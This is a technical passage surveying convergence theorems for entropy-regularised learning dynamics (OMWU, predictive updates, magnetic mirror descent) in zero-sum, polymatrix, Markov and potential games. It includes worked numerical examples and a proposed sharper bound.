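The zero-sum condition applies only to the weighted total of all players' payoffs, so two neighbours may both gain at the expense of others. The cancellation still holds for each pair. With everyone else's strategies fixed, the total is zero whether both neighbours switch strategies, only one does or neither does. The part of the total that depends on both switches at once is therefore zero, and that part is the pair's contribution to the identity.

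With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs alone don't guarantee a unique logit equilibrium. For example, the matching game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, but it still has three logit equilibria at low temperature. This game isn't polymatrix, because the third player's payoff depends jointly on the actions of the other two.

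Leonardos and colleagues also tested games in which some players have temperature zero. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, a positive temperature for one of the two players was enough for convergence. They also tested a line of seven players, with a fixed player at either end, in which each of the seven gains from matching the next player and differing from the previous one. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. With all temperatures at zero, the odd-numbered players settled on one action, while the even-numbered players settled on mixtures that varied across 100 runs. When only the first three players had positive temperatures, the final strategies of players 4 and 6 and the payoffs of players 3, 5 and 7 still varied between runs. When all seven had positive temperatures, every run reached the same point.

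### Updating against a prediction

When players move in discrete steps, the plain regularised update uses payoffs against the opponent's old strategy, which has changed by the time the player has moved. The flow doesn't have this problem.

The identity shows which payoffs would be better. Suppose the players start from π, compute their payoff vectors against some profile z, apply the regularised update and arrive at π⁺. Taking logarithms of the update, subtracting the equilibrium condition and multiplying by z − π* makes the payoff terms cancel once more:

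Σ (z(a) − π*(a)) × (log π⁺(a) − (1 − ητ) log π(a) − ητ log π*(a)) = 0.

Cen and colleagues (2021) build their analysis on this equation. They first consider an *implicit update*, which sets z = π⁺, so that each player responds to the strategy its opponent is about to adopt. The equation then rearranges into

KL(π* ‖ π⁺) = (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π) − (1 − ητ) KL(π⁺ ‖ π) − ητ KL(π⁺ ‖ π*).

The last two terms can only reduce the distance to equilibrium, so each step multiplies that distance by at most 1 − ητ for any learning rate η up to 1/τ. When ητ is small, this is close to the flow's factor of exp(−ητ). But no player can carry out the implicit update, because it requires the opponent's next strategy. At η = 1/τ, the update would reach the equilibrium in one step, because the equation that defines it would be the equilibrium condition itself.

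Cen and colleagues therefore replace π⁺ with a prediction π̄, in two ways. In their *predictive update* (PU), each player first makes a trial move, one plain regularised update from π. Each player then obtains its payoff vector against the opponent's trial move and uses it to make the real update, again starting from π. Each player needs two payoff vectors per iteration.

OMWU, the optimistic multiplicative weights update, takes only one. It makes its trial move with the payoff vector left over from the previous round's trial move, and then makes the real update from π with the new payoffs. Since all the payoffs come from trial moves, the trial moves are what the players actually play, and π serves as a private memory. Eliminating π from the two steps leaves a rule for the strategies in play:

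new π̄(a) ∝ π̄(a)^(1−ητ) × exp(η [r(a) + (1 − ητ)(r(a) − r_prev(a))]),

where r_prev is the previous payoff vector. This is the plain update with an extrapolated payoff vector, on the assumption that payoffs will go on changing roughly as they just did.

### The theorem of Cen, Wei and Chi

Let M be the largest absolute value of any entry in the payoff matrix. The theorem covers learning rates up to

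- 1/(τ + 2M) for the predictive update, and
- the smaller of 1/(2τ + 2M) and 1/(4M) for OMWU.

Within these limits, both methods satisfy the linear bound from the first section, so after t iterations KL(π* ‖ π) is at most (1 − ητ)^t times its starting value.

Twice this bound holds for the next trial move. Since the predictive update allows about twice the learning rate but uses twice as many payoff vectors per step, the two methods need about the same number of payoff vectors for the same guarantee. The players may have different temperatures. The higher one then appears in the limit on the learning rate, and the lower one determines the convergence rate.

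Two further bounds in the theorem matter in practice. KL(π* ‖ π) barely registers an error in the probability of an action that the equilibrium almost never uses. Cen and colleagues also bound the largest error in log π(a) over all actions, and this bound shrinks by a factor of (1 − ητ)^(1/2) per iteration, so the rare actions converge too. The duality gap of the trial moves in the regularised game is at most

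(1/η + 2M²/τ) × (1 − ητ)^(t−1) × KL(π* ‖ starting profile).

The number of actions enters only through the starting distance. If both players start from uniform play, with m and n actions, that distance is at most log m + log n. It takes about

(1/ητ) × log((log m + log n)/ε)

iterations to bring the KL divergence below ε. Take η = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶. With a hundred actions per player the formula gives about 16,000 iterations, and with a million actions per player it gives about 17,100. A single payoff vector, however, takes ten thousand multiplications in the first case and a trillion in the second.

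In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved that OMWU without entropy regularization also converges at a linear rate in two-player zero-sum games with a unique Nash equilibrium. Cen and Chi point out that this rate depends on unspecified quantities that vary from game to game, so the result doesn't give an iteration count. With a positive temperature, the logit equilibrium is always unique and the rate depends only on η and τ.

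### How the proof controls a wrong prediction

Setting z = π̄ in the discrete equation gives the same relation as for the implicit update, with π̄ in place of π⁺ on the right, and with two additional terms:

KL(π* ‖ π⁺) = (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π) − (1 − ητ) KL(π̄ ‖ π) − ητ KL(π̄ ‖ π*) − KL(π⁺ ‖ π̄) + E,

E = Σ (π̄(a) − π⁺(a)) × (log π̄(a) − log π⁺(a)).

Only E can hurt. It measures how far the real move ended up from the trial move.

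In the predictive update, both moves start from π and differ only in the payoffs they use, so log π̄ − log π⁺ equals η times the difference between two payoff vectors, plus a constant. A player's payoffs change by at most M times the total change in the opponent's probabilities. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds the square of such a total change by twice the KL divergence. Together these give

E ≤ ηM [KL(π⁺ ‖ π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π)].

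The relation already contains the same two divergences, with coefficients −1 and −(1 − ητ). If ηM ≤ 1 − ητ, these terms offset E, and the factor 1 − ητ per step still holds. The theorem's step-size limit for the predictive update is slightly stricter because it also covers the trial moves.

OMWU makes its trial move with older payoffs, so E also includes the previous round's prediction error. Cen and colleagues therefore track KL(π* ‖ π) + (1 − 2ηM) KL(π ‖ π̄), the distance from equilibrium plus most of the latest prediction error, and show that this sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per iteration. The sum initially equals the distance alone, because the first prediction is the same as the starting profile.

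None of the steps uses the number of actions, because Pinsker's inequality holds with the same constant for any number of actions. Unlike entropy, a Euclidean penalty on strategies would not give a constant independent of the number of actions.

Cen and colleagues ran both methods on random 100 × 100 games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. The errors fell at a linear rate, the curves of the two methods nearly coincided, and the errors after 1,000 iterations were smaller at higher temperatures. The theorem guarantees only a reduction by a factor of 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37 over those iterations. Because all the games were the same size, only the proof supports the near independence of the number of actions.

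### The plain update and magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove a linear rate without prediction for *magnetic mirror descent*. At each step, a player maximises its expected payoff minus two penalties, one for moving away from its current strategy and one for being far from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". With KL penalties and a uniform magnet, the second penalty is the entropy term and the method is the plain regularised update.

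Let h be the mirror-ascent step size, which corresponds to η = h/(1 + hτ). For two-player zero-sum matrix games their theorem requires h ≤ τ/M² and guarantees, after t steps,

KL(π* ‖ current profile) ≤ (1/(1 + hτ))^t × KL(π* ‖ starting profile).

Since 1/(1 + hτ) equals 1 − ητ, the rate has the same form as that of OMWU. The difference is in the permitted step. In terms of η, the condition h ≤ τ/M² reads

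η ≤ τ/(τ² + M²),

which is about τ/M² at low temperature, whereas OMWU's limit stays at 1/(4M) however low the temperature is.

The identity explains the difference. For the plain update, the relation for the implicit update holds with one extra term, η Σ (r(a) − r⁺(a)) × (π⁺(a) − π*(a)), where r and r⁺ are the payoffs against the old and the new strategies. By Pinsker's inequality this term is at most

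2ηM × √(KL(π⁺ ‖ π) × KL(π⁺ ‖ π*)).

This error depends on the distance from equilibrium as well as the size of the step. Only the term ητ KL(π⁺ ‖ π*), which comes from the entropy, can offset that distance, and it is weak when τ is small. The offsetting terms outweigh the error when η²M² ≤ ητ(1 − ητ), and solving for η gives the limit above. With a good prediction, the error depends only on how far the strategies move within an iteration, and the terms that offset it do not weaken as τ falls.

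The plain update needs a limit like this on η. In matching pennies, where M = 1, the local stability test implies that the equilibrium is repelling once η exceeds 2τ/(τ² + 1). The theorem's limit is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible one that depends only on τ and M.

Sokota and colleagues state their theorem for a wider class of problems, which allows other ways of measuring distance and magnets that aren't uniform. With a non-uniform magnet, play converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty towards the magnet instead of an entropy bonus. Moving the magnet during learning is one way to approach a Nash equilibrium. The method is also simple, since each iteration needs one update and one payoff vector. They compared it with both of Cen and colleagues' algorithms on four matrix games taken from a variant of the board game Diplomacy, the largest of which was 50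 × 50. Each algorithm used the largest step its theory allows, and all three converged at a linear rate.

### A worked example

Suppose the first player's payoff matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second player's payoffs are the negatives of these. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two players give to their first actions. For the first player, the first action's expected payoff exceeds the second's by 5q − 2, and for the second player the difference is 2 − 5p. At the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so p = q = 0.4. At τ = 0.01 the logit equilibrium is close to this, with p = 0.4008 and q = 0.3992.

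Near this equilibrium, a small change in the second player's log-odds changes q by q(1 − q) ≈ 0.24 times as much, and the first player's payoff difference by 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 times as much. The effect in the other direction has the same size and the opposite sign. So the interaction strength ‖B‖ is 1.2, and by the local stability test the plain update converges only if

η < 2τ/(τ² + 1.44) = 0.02/1.4401 ≈ 0.0139.

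For OMWU, M = 2, and the limit is the smaller of 1/(0.02 + 4) ≈ 0.249 and 1/8 = 0.125. OMWU may therefore use a learning rate nine times as large as the largest one at which the plain update is even locally stable. At η = 0.125, the plain update makes a small displacement grow by about 1% per step. (Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff changes none of the updates and lowers M to 1.5, so the theorem in fact covers OMWU up to 1/6.)

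One iteration illustrates the effect of the prediction. Both players start at 0.5 and use η = 0.125. The payoff differences are 0.5 and −0.5, so a plain update would move p up to 0.516 and q down to 0.484. This moves the first player away from its equilibrium strategy, because the second player currently plays its first action too often. Against these trial strategies, the payoff differences are 0.42 and −0.58. The actual update applies these differences from the starting point of 0.5, giving p = 0.513 and q = 0.482. Compared with the plain update, the first player moves slightly less far from its equilibrium strategy and the second moves slightly further toward its own. Over many rounds, these corrections make the strategies spiral inward instead of outward.

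The table compares the three methods in this game. Each uses the largest learning rate for which its theorem, with M = 2, guarantees convergence from every interior starting point. The last column comes from the eigenvalues of each method near the equilibrium.

| Method | Payoff vectors per iteration | Learning rate | Iterations to cut the KL divergence tenfold, guaranteed | The same, near the equilibrium |
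|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 1 | 0.0025 | 92,000 | 56,000 |
| Predictive update | 2 | 0.249 | 920 | 25 |
| OMWU | 1 | 0.125 | 1,840 | 90 |

Even at its best learning rate for local convergence, about 0.007, the plain update needs some 33,000 iterations for each factor of ten.

OMWU converges about twenty times as fast here as its theorem guarantees. Near the equilibrium, the entropy reduces the KL divergence by about 2ητ = 0.25% per iteration, and the prediction reduces it by about (η‖B‖)² = 2.25%. The prediction's effect depends on the game. If each player has a dominant action, then at low temperature both players almost always play it, so ‖B‖ is nearly zero and almost all of the reduction comes from the entropy. The theorem's rate must also hold for such games, where it is within a factor of two of the true rate near the equilibrium.

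### OMWU and plain updates on networks

Ao, Cen and Chi (2022), in *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games*, extend the OMWU result to zero-sum polymatrix games. Each player needs only its own payoff vector, and the number of iterations needed to bring the QRE-gap below ε is, up to logarithmic factors,

(d × M/τ) × log(1/ε),

where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has and M is now the largest entry in any of the pairwise payoff matrices. The total number of players doesn't appear. A ring of a thousand players, each with two neighbours, has the same bound as a ring of ten. A player connected to everyone else raises it in proportion to the size of the network, because that player's payoffs are sums over all the others and so have a larger range relative to τ. With delayed payoffs the same method still converges at a linear rate under suitable conditions, but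 it requires a smaller learning rate.

The plain update also converges on these networks. Sokota and colleagues' theorem requires only that the payoff part of the cancellation identity never has the wrong sign, and in a zero-sum polymatrix game that part is zero. Replacing M with d × M changes their step condition to h ≤ τ/(dM)², so a player with many connections slows the plain update more than OMWU.

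### Games with several moves

In a game such as poker, a player makes a sequence of decisions, some without knowing the opponent's cards. Sokota and colleagues, like Hou, describe strategies through sequences of moves. The payoff of a two-player zero-sum game is then still linear in each player's strategy, so the same cancellation occurs. With an entropy function adapted to the decision tree, their method converges at a linear rate to the logit equilibrium of the reduced normal form. They describe this as the first linear rate for such games by a method that uses only first derivatives.

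The *agent* QRE of McKelvey and Palfrey, a second concept for these games, applies the logit response separately at each decision point, and its predictions generally differ from those of the normal-form QRE. The method converged to the agent QRE in all four test games when it updated separately at each decision point with a step size of τ/10, though no theorem covers this version. The largest test game was the simplified poker game Leduc, with 9,300 non-terminal histories. Gambit had difficulty producing accurate reference solutions for the normal-form equilibrium in the two largest games, so Sokota and colleagues measured the duality gap of the regularised game in those two.

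In a *Markov game*, the players choose actions simultaneously in each state, receive payoffs and move to a new state with probabilities that depend on their actions. Payoffs are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. A player's overall payoff is no longer linear in its strategy, because changing its behaviour in one state changes how often the players visit the others. But if we hold the values of the successor states fixed, each state is an ordinary zero-sum matrix game.

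Cen and colleagues use this structure in two nested loops. The inner loop runs the predictive update or OMWU on the matrix game at each state, and the outer loop recomputes the values. The outer loop's error shrinks by the factor γ each time. The total number of iterations is of order

(1/(τ(1 − γ)²)) × (log(1/ε))²,

up to logarithmic factors, with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is slightly slower than a linear rate, because every outer round needs an inner run of length log(1/ε). The bound doesn't grow with the number of states. In a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99, the error fell faster at higher temperatures, as the bound suggests.

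Players in the nested method have to wait for the matrix games to settle before anyone's values change. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), by Cen, Chi, Du and Xiao, removes the inner loop. Each player makes one OMWU step at every state and then moves its value estimates a fraction ητ of the way towards their new targets. Cen and Chi report a true linear rate of 1 − ητ for the last iterate. But the learning rate must be of order (1 − γ)³ divided by the number of states, and the iteration count becomes

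(number of states/((1 − γ)⁴ τ)) × log(1/ε).

At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁴ is 10⁸, compared with 10⁴ for the nested method. These are upper bounds and may be far from what happens in practice. Cen and Chi list improving the dependence on the number of states and on γ as an open problem.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026), the most recent extension, combines networks with states. It considers N players and a fixed number of stages H. The payoffs at each stage are sums over pairs of neighbours and add up to zero over all players. At each state, chance selects one "controller" with fixed probabilities, and only the controller's action influences the next state. Every controller must be a neighbour of all the other players. Without such restrictions on the transitions, the next state could depend jointly on the actions of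 two other players. A player's future payoffs would then no longer split into pairwise terms, and the cancellation would fail.

Ma's method makes one OMWU step per iteration at every stage and state while the value estimates follow slowly. For learning rates up to the smaller of 1/(16N²H) and 1/(2τ), the QRE-gap at stage h after t iterations is at most

constant × (t + H − h + 2)^(2(H−h)) × (1 − ητ)^t.

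At the last stage this is a linear rate. At earlier stages it has an extra factor, a power of t, because their payoffs depend on the values of later stages, which are still converging. Bringing every stage's gap below ε takes about (N²H²/τ) × log(1/ε) iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Ma leaves the entropy bonus out of the values passed back from each stage to the previous one. If each player's value included its future entropy, the players' values would add up to more than zero and the earlier stages would no longer be zero-sum games.

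Ma assumes that every player knows the pairwise payoffs and the transition probabilities and sees everyone's current strategies, while in Cen and colleagues' matrix games a player sees only its own payoff vector. In Ma's experiments on ten random games with three players, five stages and two states, the method reached essentially the same Nash gaps as a baseline that solves the stages one after another. The comparison counts one iteration of Ma's method, which updates the games at all ten combinations of stage and state, as equal to a single update of one such game in the baseline, so it doesn't show that the single loop saves computation.

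Results of this kind require a fixed number of stages. Ma notes that in the infinite-horizon version of these networked games, it is PPAD-hard to compute even approximate stationary equilibria, in which behaviour depends only on the current state.

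## Potential games: a finite-time bound

The zero-sum proofs measure progress by the distance to the unique logit equilibrium. When players' interests agree, a game can have several logit equilibria, so there is no single point to measure from. In potential games, we can instead track a function that increases every round if the players take small enough steps. This function gives a finite-time bound for the plain regularised update at any temperature, but the bound is weaker than the linear rates for zero-sum games.

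### One function for everyone's incentives

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In these games, when one player alone switches action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function Φ. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give this two-player example.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
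|---|---|---|
| First player: A | payoffs 5, 2; Φ = 4 | payoffs −1, −2; Φ = 0 |
| First player: B | payoffs −5, −4; Φ = −6 | payoffs 1, 4; Φ = 2 |

If the second player plays A and the first switches from B to A, the first gains 10, and Φ rises from −6 to 4. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. In any potential game, a combination of actions that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gained by switching would also raise Φ.

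In an *identical-interest* game, such as the matching game, all players receive the same payoff, and that payoff is itself a potential. Congestion games are potential games too. In the earlier example, each of the ten commuters loses 0.1 for every other commuter on the same road, and Φ is −0.1 times the number of pairs who share a road.

Cen and colleagues (2022) scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and shift Φ to lie between 0 and Φmax. Φ can have a wider range than the payoffs. Among the commuters, 45 pairs share a road if everyone takes the same one and 20 pairs do if they split evenly, so Φmax is 2.5, while no commuter loses more than 0.9. With N players, Φmax can be as large as N, because players switching one at a time can get from any combination of actions to any other in at most N switches, and each switch changes Φ by at most 1. In an identical-interest game, Φmax is 1 regardless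 of the number of players.

For mixed strategies, let Φ(π) be the expected potential. The regularised potential is then, as before,

Φ_τ(π) = Φ(π) + τ × (sum of all players' entropies).

When one player changes strategy alone, the other players' entropies stay the same, so Φ_τ changes by the change in that player's expected payoff plus τ times the change in that player's entropy. This equals the change in the player's regularised payoff, so Φ_τ is a potential for the regularised game.

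The partial derivative of Φ_τ with respect to π(a), the probability of one player's action a, is g(a) = r(a) − τ log π(a), plus a constant that is the same for all of that player's actions. At a logit equilibrium, g has the same value for all of each player's actions, so shifting probability between them does not change Φ_τ to first order. The logit equilibria are exactly the stationary points of Φ_τ at which every action has positive probability, and they include its maximum.

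### A rising function in place of a shrinking distance

Without the cancellation that zero-sum games provide, learning may move the players away from a given equilibrium. This is often desirable. In the matching game at low temperature, for example, players who lean towards the first action should move away from the equilibrium that favours the second.

Φ_τ needs no target. Under the smooth Q-learning flow, π(a) changes at the rate π(a) × (g(a) − average of g under π). Multiplying by the slopes and adding up gives

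dΦ_τ/dt = sum over players of the variance of g(a) when the player draws a from π.

A variance is never negative, and these are all zero only if every player's g is constant, that is, at a logit equilibrium.

Leonardos and Piliouras use this argument to prove convergence for the larger class of *weighted* potential games, in which player k's payoff changes by w_k times the change in Φ, with w_k > 0. Players may also have different temperatures τ_k. The function that increases during play is then Φ plus the sum over players of τ_k/w_k times player k's entropy. From any starting point that gives every action positive probability, play converges to a compact connected set of logit equilibria, or to a single equilibrium if the equilibria are isolated. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

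Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, reach the same conclusion for a different rule and for populations of learners who start with different strategies. Each agent averages its past regrets, meaning the payoffs it missed by not choosing each action, and plays a softmax of them. The differences within each population disappear over time, leaving dynamics like those of smooth Q-learning.

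### How equilibria appear and vanish

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start, the current temperature and the earlier temperatures they have passed through. Leonardos and Piliouras analyze this for two-player coordination games with two actions per player. In one of their examples, the Stag Hunt, each player gets 3 if both hunt the stag and 1.5 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2.

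If the other player hunts the stag with probability p, hunting it pays 2.5p − 1.5 more than hunting hares. When both players have the same temperature, every logit equilibrium is symmetric and solves

log(p/(1 − p)) = (2.5p − 1.5)/τ.

At τ = 0.2 the solutions are about 0.99, 0.65 and 0.0006. As τ rises, the upper two move towards each other. At τ ≈ 0.363 they merge at p ≈ 0.82 and disappear (a *saddle-node bifurcation*), leaving only the hare equilibrium.

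Suppose two players have settled on hunting stag at τ = 0.2. If the temperature rises to 0.4, their equilibrium no longer exists, and p drifts down to about 0.03. If the temperature then returns to 0.2, the stag equilibrium exists again, but p is now far below 0.65, so the players keep hunting hare and earn half their original payoffs.

Leonardos and Piliouras show that this depends on the shape of the set of logit equilibria, taken over all pairs of temperatures. In the Stag Hunt the set has two separate pieces. In the upper piece both players hunt stag with probability above 0.6, the probability at the mixed Nash equilibrium, and in the lower piece both do so with probability below 1/2. Once play has dropped from the upper piece to the lower one, lowering the temperature doesn't bring it back, and play ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Strong enough exploration by one player alone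 can cause the drop.

The set can also be connected, as in the paper's version of the Battle of the Sexes. The players want to match, but one prefers the first action (payoffs 1.5 and 1) and the other prefers the second (payoffs 1 and 2). The outcome depends on how strongly each player explores and when.

Exploration can raise or lower payoffs because a risk-dominant equilibrium doesn't always have high payoffs. For any number M, Leonardos and Piliouras construct potential games in which a period of exploration multiplies every player's payoff by at least M, and others in which it divides every player's payoff by at least M.

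Larger games show similar transitions in simulation. In a random two-player potential game with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started learning near each of the 100 combinations of pure actions. Play first settled at various local maxima. When the temperature peaked, all runs converged to nearly uniform play, and as it fell they moved to the same combination, which was the best one in this game. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports a single fixed point of Q-learning at high exploration rates and several below a critical rate, which increases with the number of players.

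### The theorem of Cen, Chen and Chi

In the setting of Cen and colleagues, N players start from uniform play, and in each round all of them apply the regularised update at once. The learning rate must satisfy

η ≤ 1 / (2 × (min(√N, 2Φmax) + τ)).

Then the average of the QRE-gaps over the first T rounds is at most

4/(ητT) + (2/τ) × √(2Φmax/(ηT)).

The second term dominates in long runs. With the largest permitted η, bringing the average gap below ε takes a number of iterations of order

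min(√N, Φmax) × Φmax / (τ²ε²).

The bound on the number of iterations does not depend on the number of actions or, in identical-interest games, on the number of players N. In other games, it depends on N partly through Φmax. Cen and colleagues describe the growth as sublinear in N, which is right if Φmax stays fixed. If Φmax grows in proportion to N, as it does when each player's payoff depends only on its own action, the bound grows as N^1.5.

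For N = 4, Φmax = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the order formula gives a million iterations. Here η is at most 1/4.2 ≈ 0.238, and with the constants included the bound becomes 168/T + 58/√T, which falls to 0.01 after about 34 million iterations. For the first 3,700 iterations the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the whole range of the payoffs.

The learning rate is more encouraging. With four players it stays near 0.25 however low the temperature, unlike the plain update's limit in zero-sum games, and the method does not need to predict the next payoffs.

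### Step one: the potential rises

Suppose one player updates while the others stand still. Taking logarithms of the update shows that its regularised payoff rises by

(1/η − τ) KL(π⁺ ‖ π) + (1/η) KL(π ‖ π⁺),

where π is its old strategy and π⁺ its new one. But the players move together, so each responds to payoffs that the others' moves have already made out of date. Cen and colleagues bound the damage in two ways. Let J be the symmetrised KL divergence between the old and new profiles, summed over players.

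The first way switches the players to their new strategies one at a time. Each player's error is at most the change in the other players' joint play times the change in its own strategy. Pinsker's inequality bounds both by square roots of KL divergences, and adding N such products gives at most √N × J. The second way expands Φ directly and bounds the error by 2Φmax × J, which is better for large identical-interest games. Using the smaller of the two,

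rise in Φ_τ ≥ (1/η − min(√N, 2Φmax) − τ) × J.

The bound on η makes the bracketed term at least 1/(2η), so Φ_τ rises in every round in which any player moves. The error here depends only on how far the players move, not on their distance from equilibrium, so η need not shrink with τ.

Φ_τ is bounded above, so the players' strategies must eventually change little from round to round. Uniform play has the highest entropy, so Φ_τ rises by at most Φmax from a uniform start, and the J values of all rounds add up to at most 2ηΦmax. In the numerical example, this bound is 0.48 for a run of any length.

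### Step two: tracking the logit response

A player who barely moves could in principle be far from its logit response. To exclude this, Cen and colleagues introduce an auxiliary sequence ξ that follows the same rule as the strategy but without rescaling the probabilities to add up to one:

new ξ(a) = ξ(a)^(1−ητ) × exp(η r(a)).

Dividing ξ by its total gives back the strategy, and doing the same to exp(r(a)/τ) gives the logit response. So the player is close to its logit response when log ξ is close to r/τ. The rule for ξ implies

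new log ξ − new r/τ = (1 − ητ)(log ξ − r/τ) + (r − new r)/τ.

Each round shrinks the difference by a fraction ητ, and the change in payoffs increases it again. By Pinsker's inequality, no payoff changes by more than √J in a round. Leaving out the rescaling keeps its factor, which differs from round to round, out of the recursion.

### Step three: adding up the gaps

Let d be the largest entry of |log ξ − r/τ| over all players and actions. The QRE-gap is τ times a KL divergence between two strategies. This divergence is at most the largest difference between the logarithms of the two strategies, which is at most 2d, so the gap is at most 2τd.

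In the summed recursion, a movement in one round affects all later rounds, with weights 1, 1 − ητ, (1 − ητ)² and so on, which add up to at most 1/(ητ). The sum of the gaps is therefore at most a constant plus 2/(ητ) times the sum of the √J values. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the √J values is at most √T times the square root of the total of J, and so at most √(2ηΦmaxT). Dividing by T gives the 1/√T in the theorem.

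### A sharper third step

Cen and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε can improve. It can improve with a change to the third step that isn't in their paper. The bound 2τd is loose near a logit response, where the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference in logarithms. *Hoeffding's lemma*, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, gives KL ≤ d²/2, so the gap is at most τd²/2.

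Squaring the recursion of step two, and using the fact that the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, gives

new d² ≤ (1 − ητ) d² + J/(ητ³).

The J values add up to at most 2ηΦmax, and from a uniform start d is at most 1/τ. Summing over the run then shows that the average QRE-gap is at most

(Φmax/τ + 1/2) / (ητ²T).

This falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. The table uses the largest permitted learning rate with N = 4 and Φmax = 1.

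| τ | ε | Iterations, published bound | Iterations, sharper third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁵ |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 3.4 × 10⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁸ |

The drawback is a factor of 1/τ³ where the published bound has 1/τ². For approximate Nash equilibria, where τ shrinks in proportion to ε, the iteration count therefore remains of order ε⁻⁴ up to logarithmic factors.

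### The experiment

Cen and colleagues tested the method on games with four players and 20 actions each. They drew the potential of each of the 160,000 action combinations independently from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, and averaged the results over ten runs. Φ_τ rose steadily, as step one implies. Play approached a logit equilibrium faster at τ = 0.01 than at τ = 0.001, but the Nash gap stopped falling earlier, and at a much higher value, because the entropy term was larger.

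They compared this with gradient ascent applied directly to the probabilities, with a step of 1/160, the largest its theory allows. Each method used its own theoretical limit, so the comparison partly reflects how conservative those limits are. All the games have the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the claims about the numbers of players and actions. It also doesn't show whether the bound is tight. At τ = 0.001 the theorem would require about 3 × 10¹¹ iterations for an average gap of 0.01.

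### The last iterate and the missing linear rate

The theorem bounds an average because the gap can rise from one round to the next. Suppose two players in the matching game at τ = 0.4 both choose the first action with probability 0.501. This is close to uniform play, which is an unstable equilibrium at this temperature, so the gap starts near zero. With the largest permitted learning rate, the players take about 170 rounds to raise the probability of the first action to 0.6. The gap rises to about 0.001 on the way to the equilibrium at 0.86, then falls back to zero.

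The QRE-gap of the last iterate does tend to zero in the long run. The J values have a finite sum, so they tend to zero, and the recursion of step two then forces d and the gap to zero as well. But this argument does not bound the gap at a given round. Once play is near an equilibrium at which Φ_τ curves downwards in every direction, the eigenvalue test gives a linear rate, but no comparable bound covers the time that players may spend near saddle points before that. A linear rate holds from the start only when the temperature is high enough to rule out multiple equilibria, as in the 2024 theorem of Sun and colleagues, which covers potential games among others.

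Research since 2022 has improved other parts of the picture. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, study the update at τ = 0, which is multiplicative weights. With η = 1/(2√N), the average Nash gap over T rounds is at most

(2Φmax/T) × (1 + 2√N/(cδ)).

Here c is the smallest total probability that any player gives to its currently best actions during the run, and δ is the smallest difference between a player's best and second-best payoffs. The rate is 1/T, but c and δ depend on the run, and c can be arbitrarily small. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) had proved last-iterate convergence for the same rule, but without a rate.

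The constants are a real obstacle. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, construct two-player potential games with m actions each in which multiplicative weights needs at least 2^(constant × m log m) iterations to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even though the required accuracy is only polynomial in 1/m. Multiplicative weights responds to the sum of all past payoffs, so if one action is better than another by 1 for a thousand rounds and then becomes worse by 1, the player needs another thousand rounds to become indifferent again.

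With a positive temperature, the weight on old payoffs decays, so the same reversal takes at most about (log 2)/(ητ) rounds, or 29 in the numerical example. Cen and colleagues' iteration count for approximate Nash equilibria is polynomial in 1/ε and depends only logarithmically on m. Adding a little entropy therefore reduces the time from exponential to polynomial in the games of Anagnostides and colleagues.

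Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, extend the regularised update to games that are only approximately potential games. In an *α-potential game*, a player's gain from switching may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. Their penalty is a KL divergence from a reference strategy, which is equivalent to the entropy term if the reference is uniform. For a randomly chosen iterate, the expected sum of the N players' gaps is at most of order N^1.5/√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus Nα and an error from estimating payoffs from data. Every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α, but the Nα term then makes the bound uninformative. The dependence on T is no better than in the 2022 result.

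When players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, convergence is harder to prove. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) proves it for the best iterate.

### Which equilibrium learning reaches

The QRE-gap can be zero at a poor equilibrium. If the players of the matching game start from uniform play, as the theorem's explicit bound assumes, they stay there at every temperature. Their gap is zero from the first round, and each expects a payoff of 0.5. At τ = 0.4, either of the outer equilibria would give each player about 0.75.

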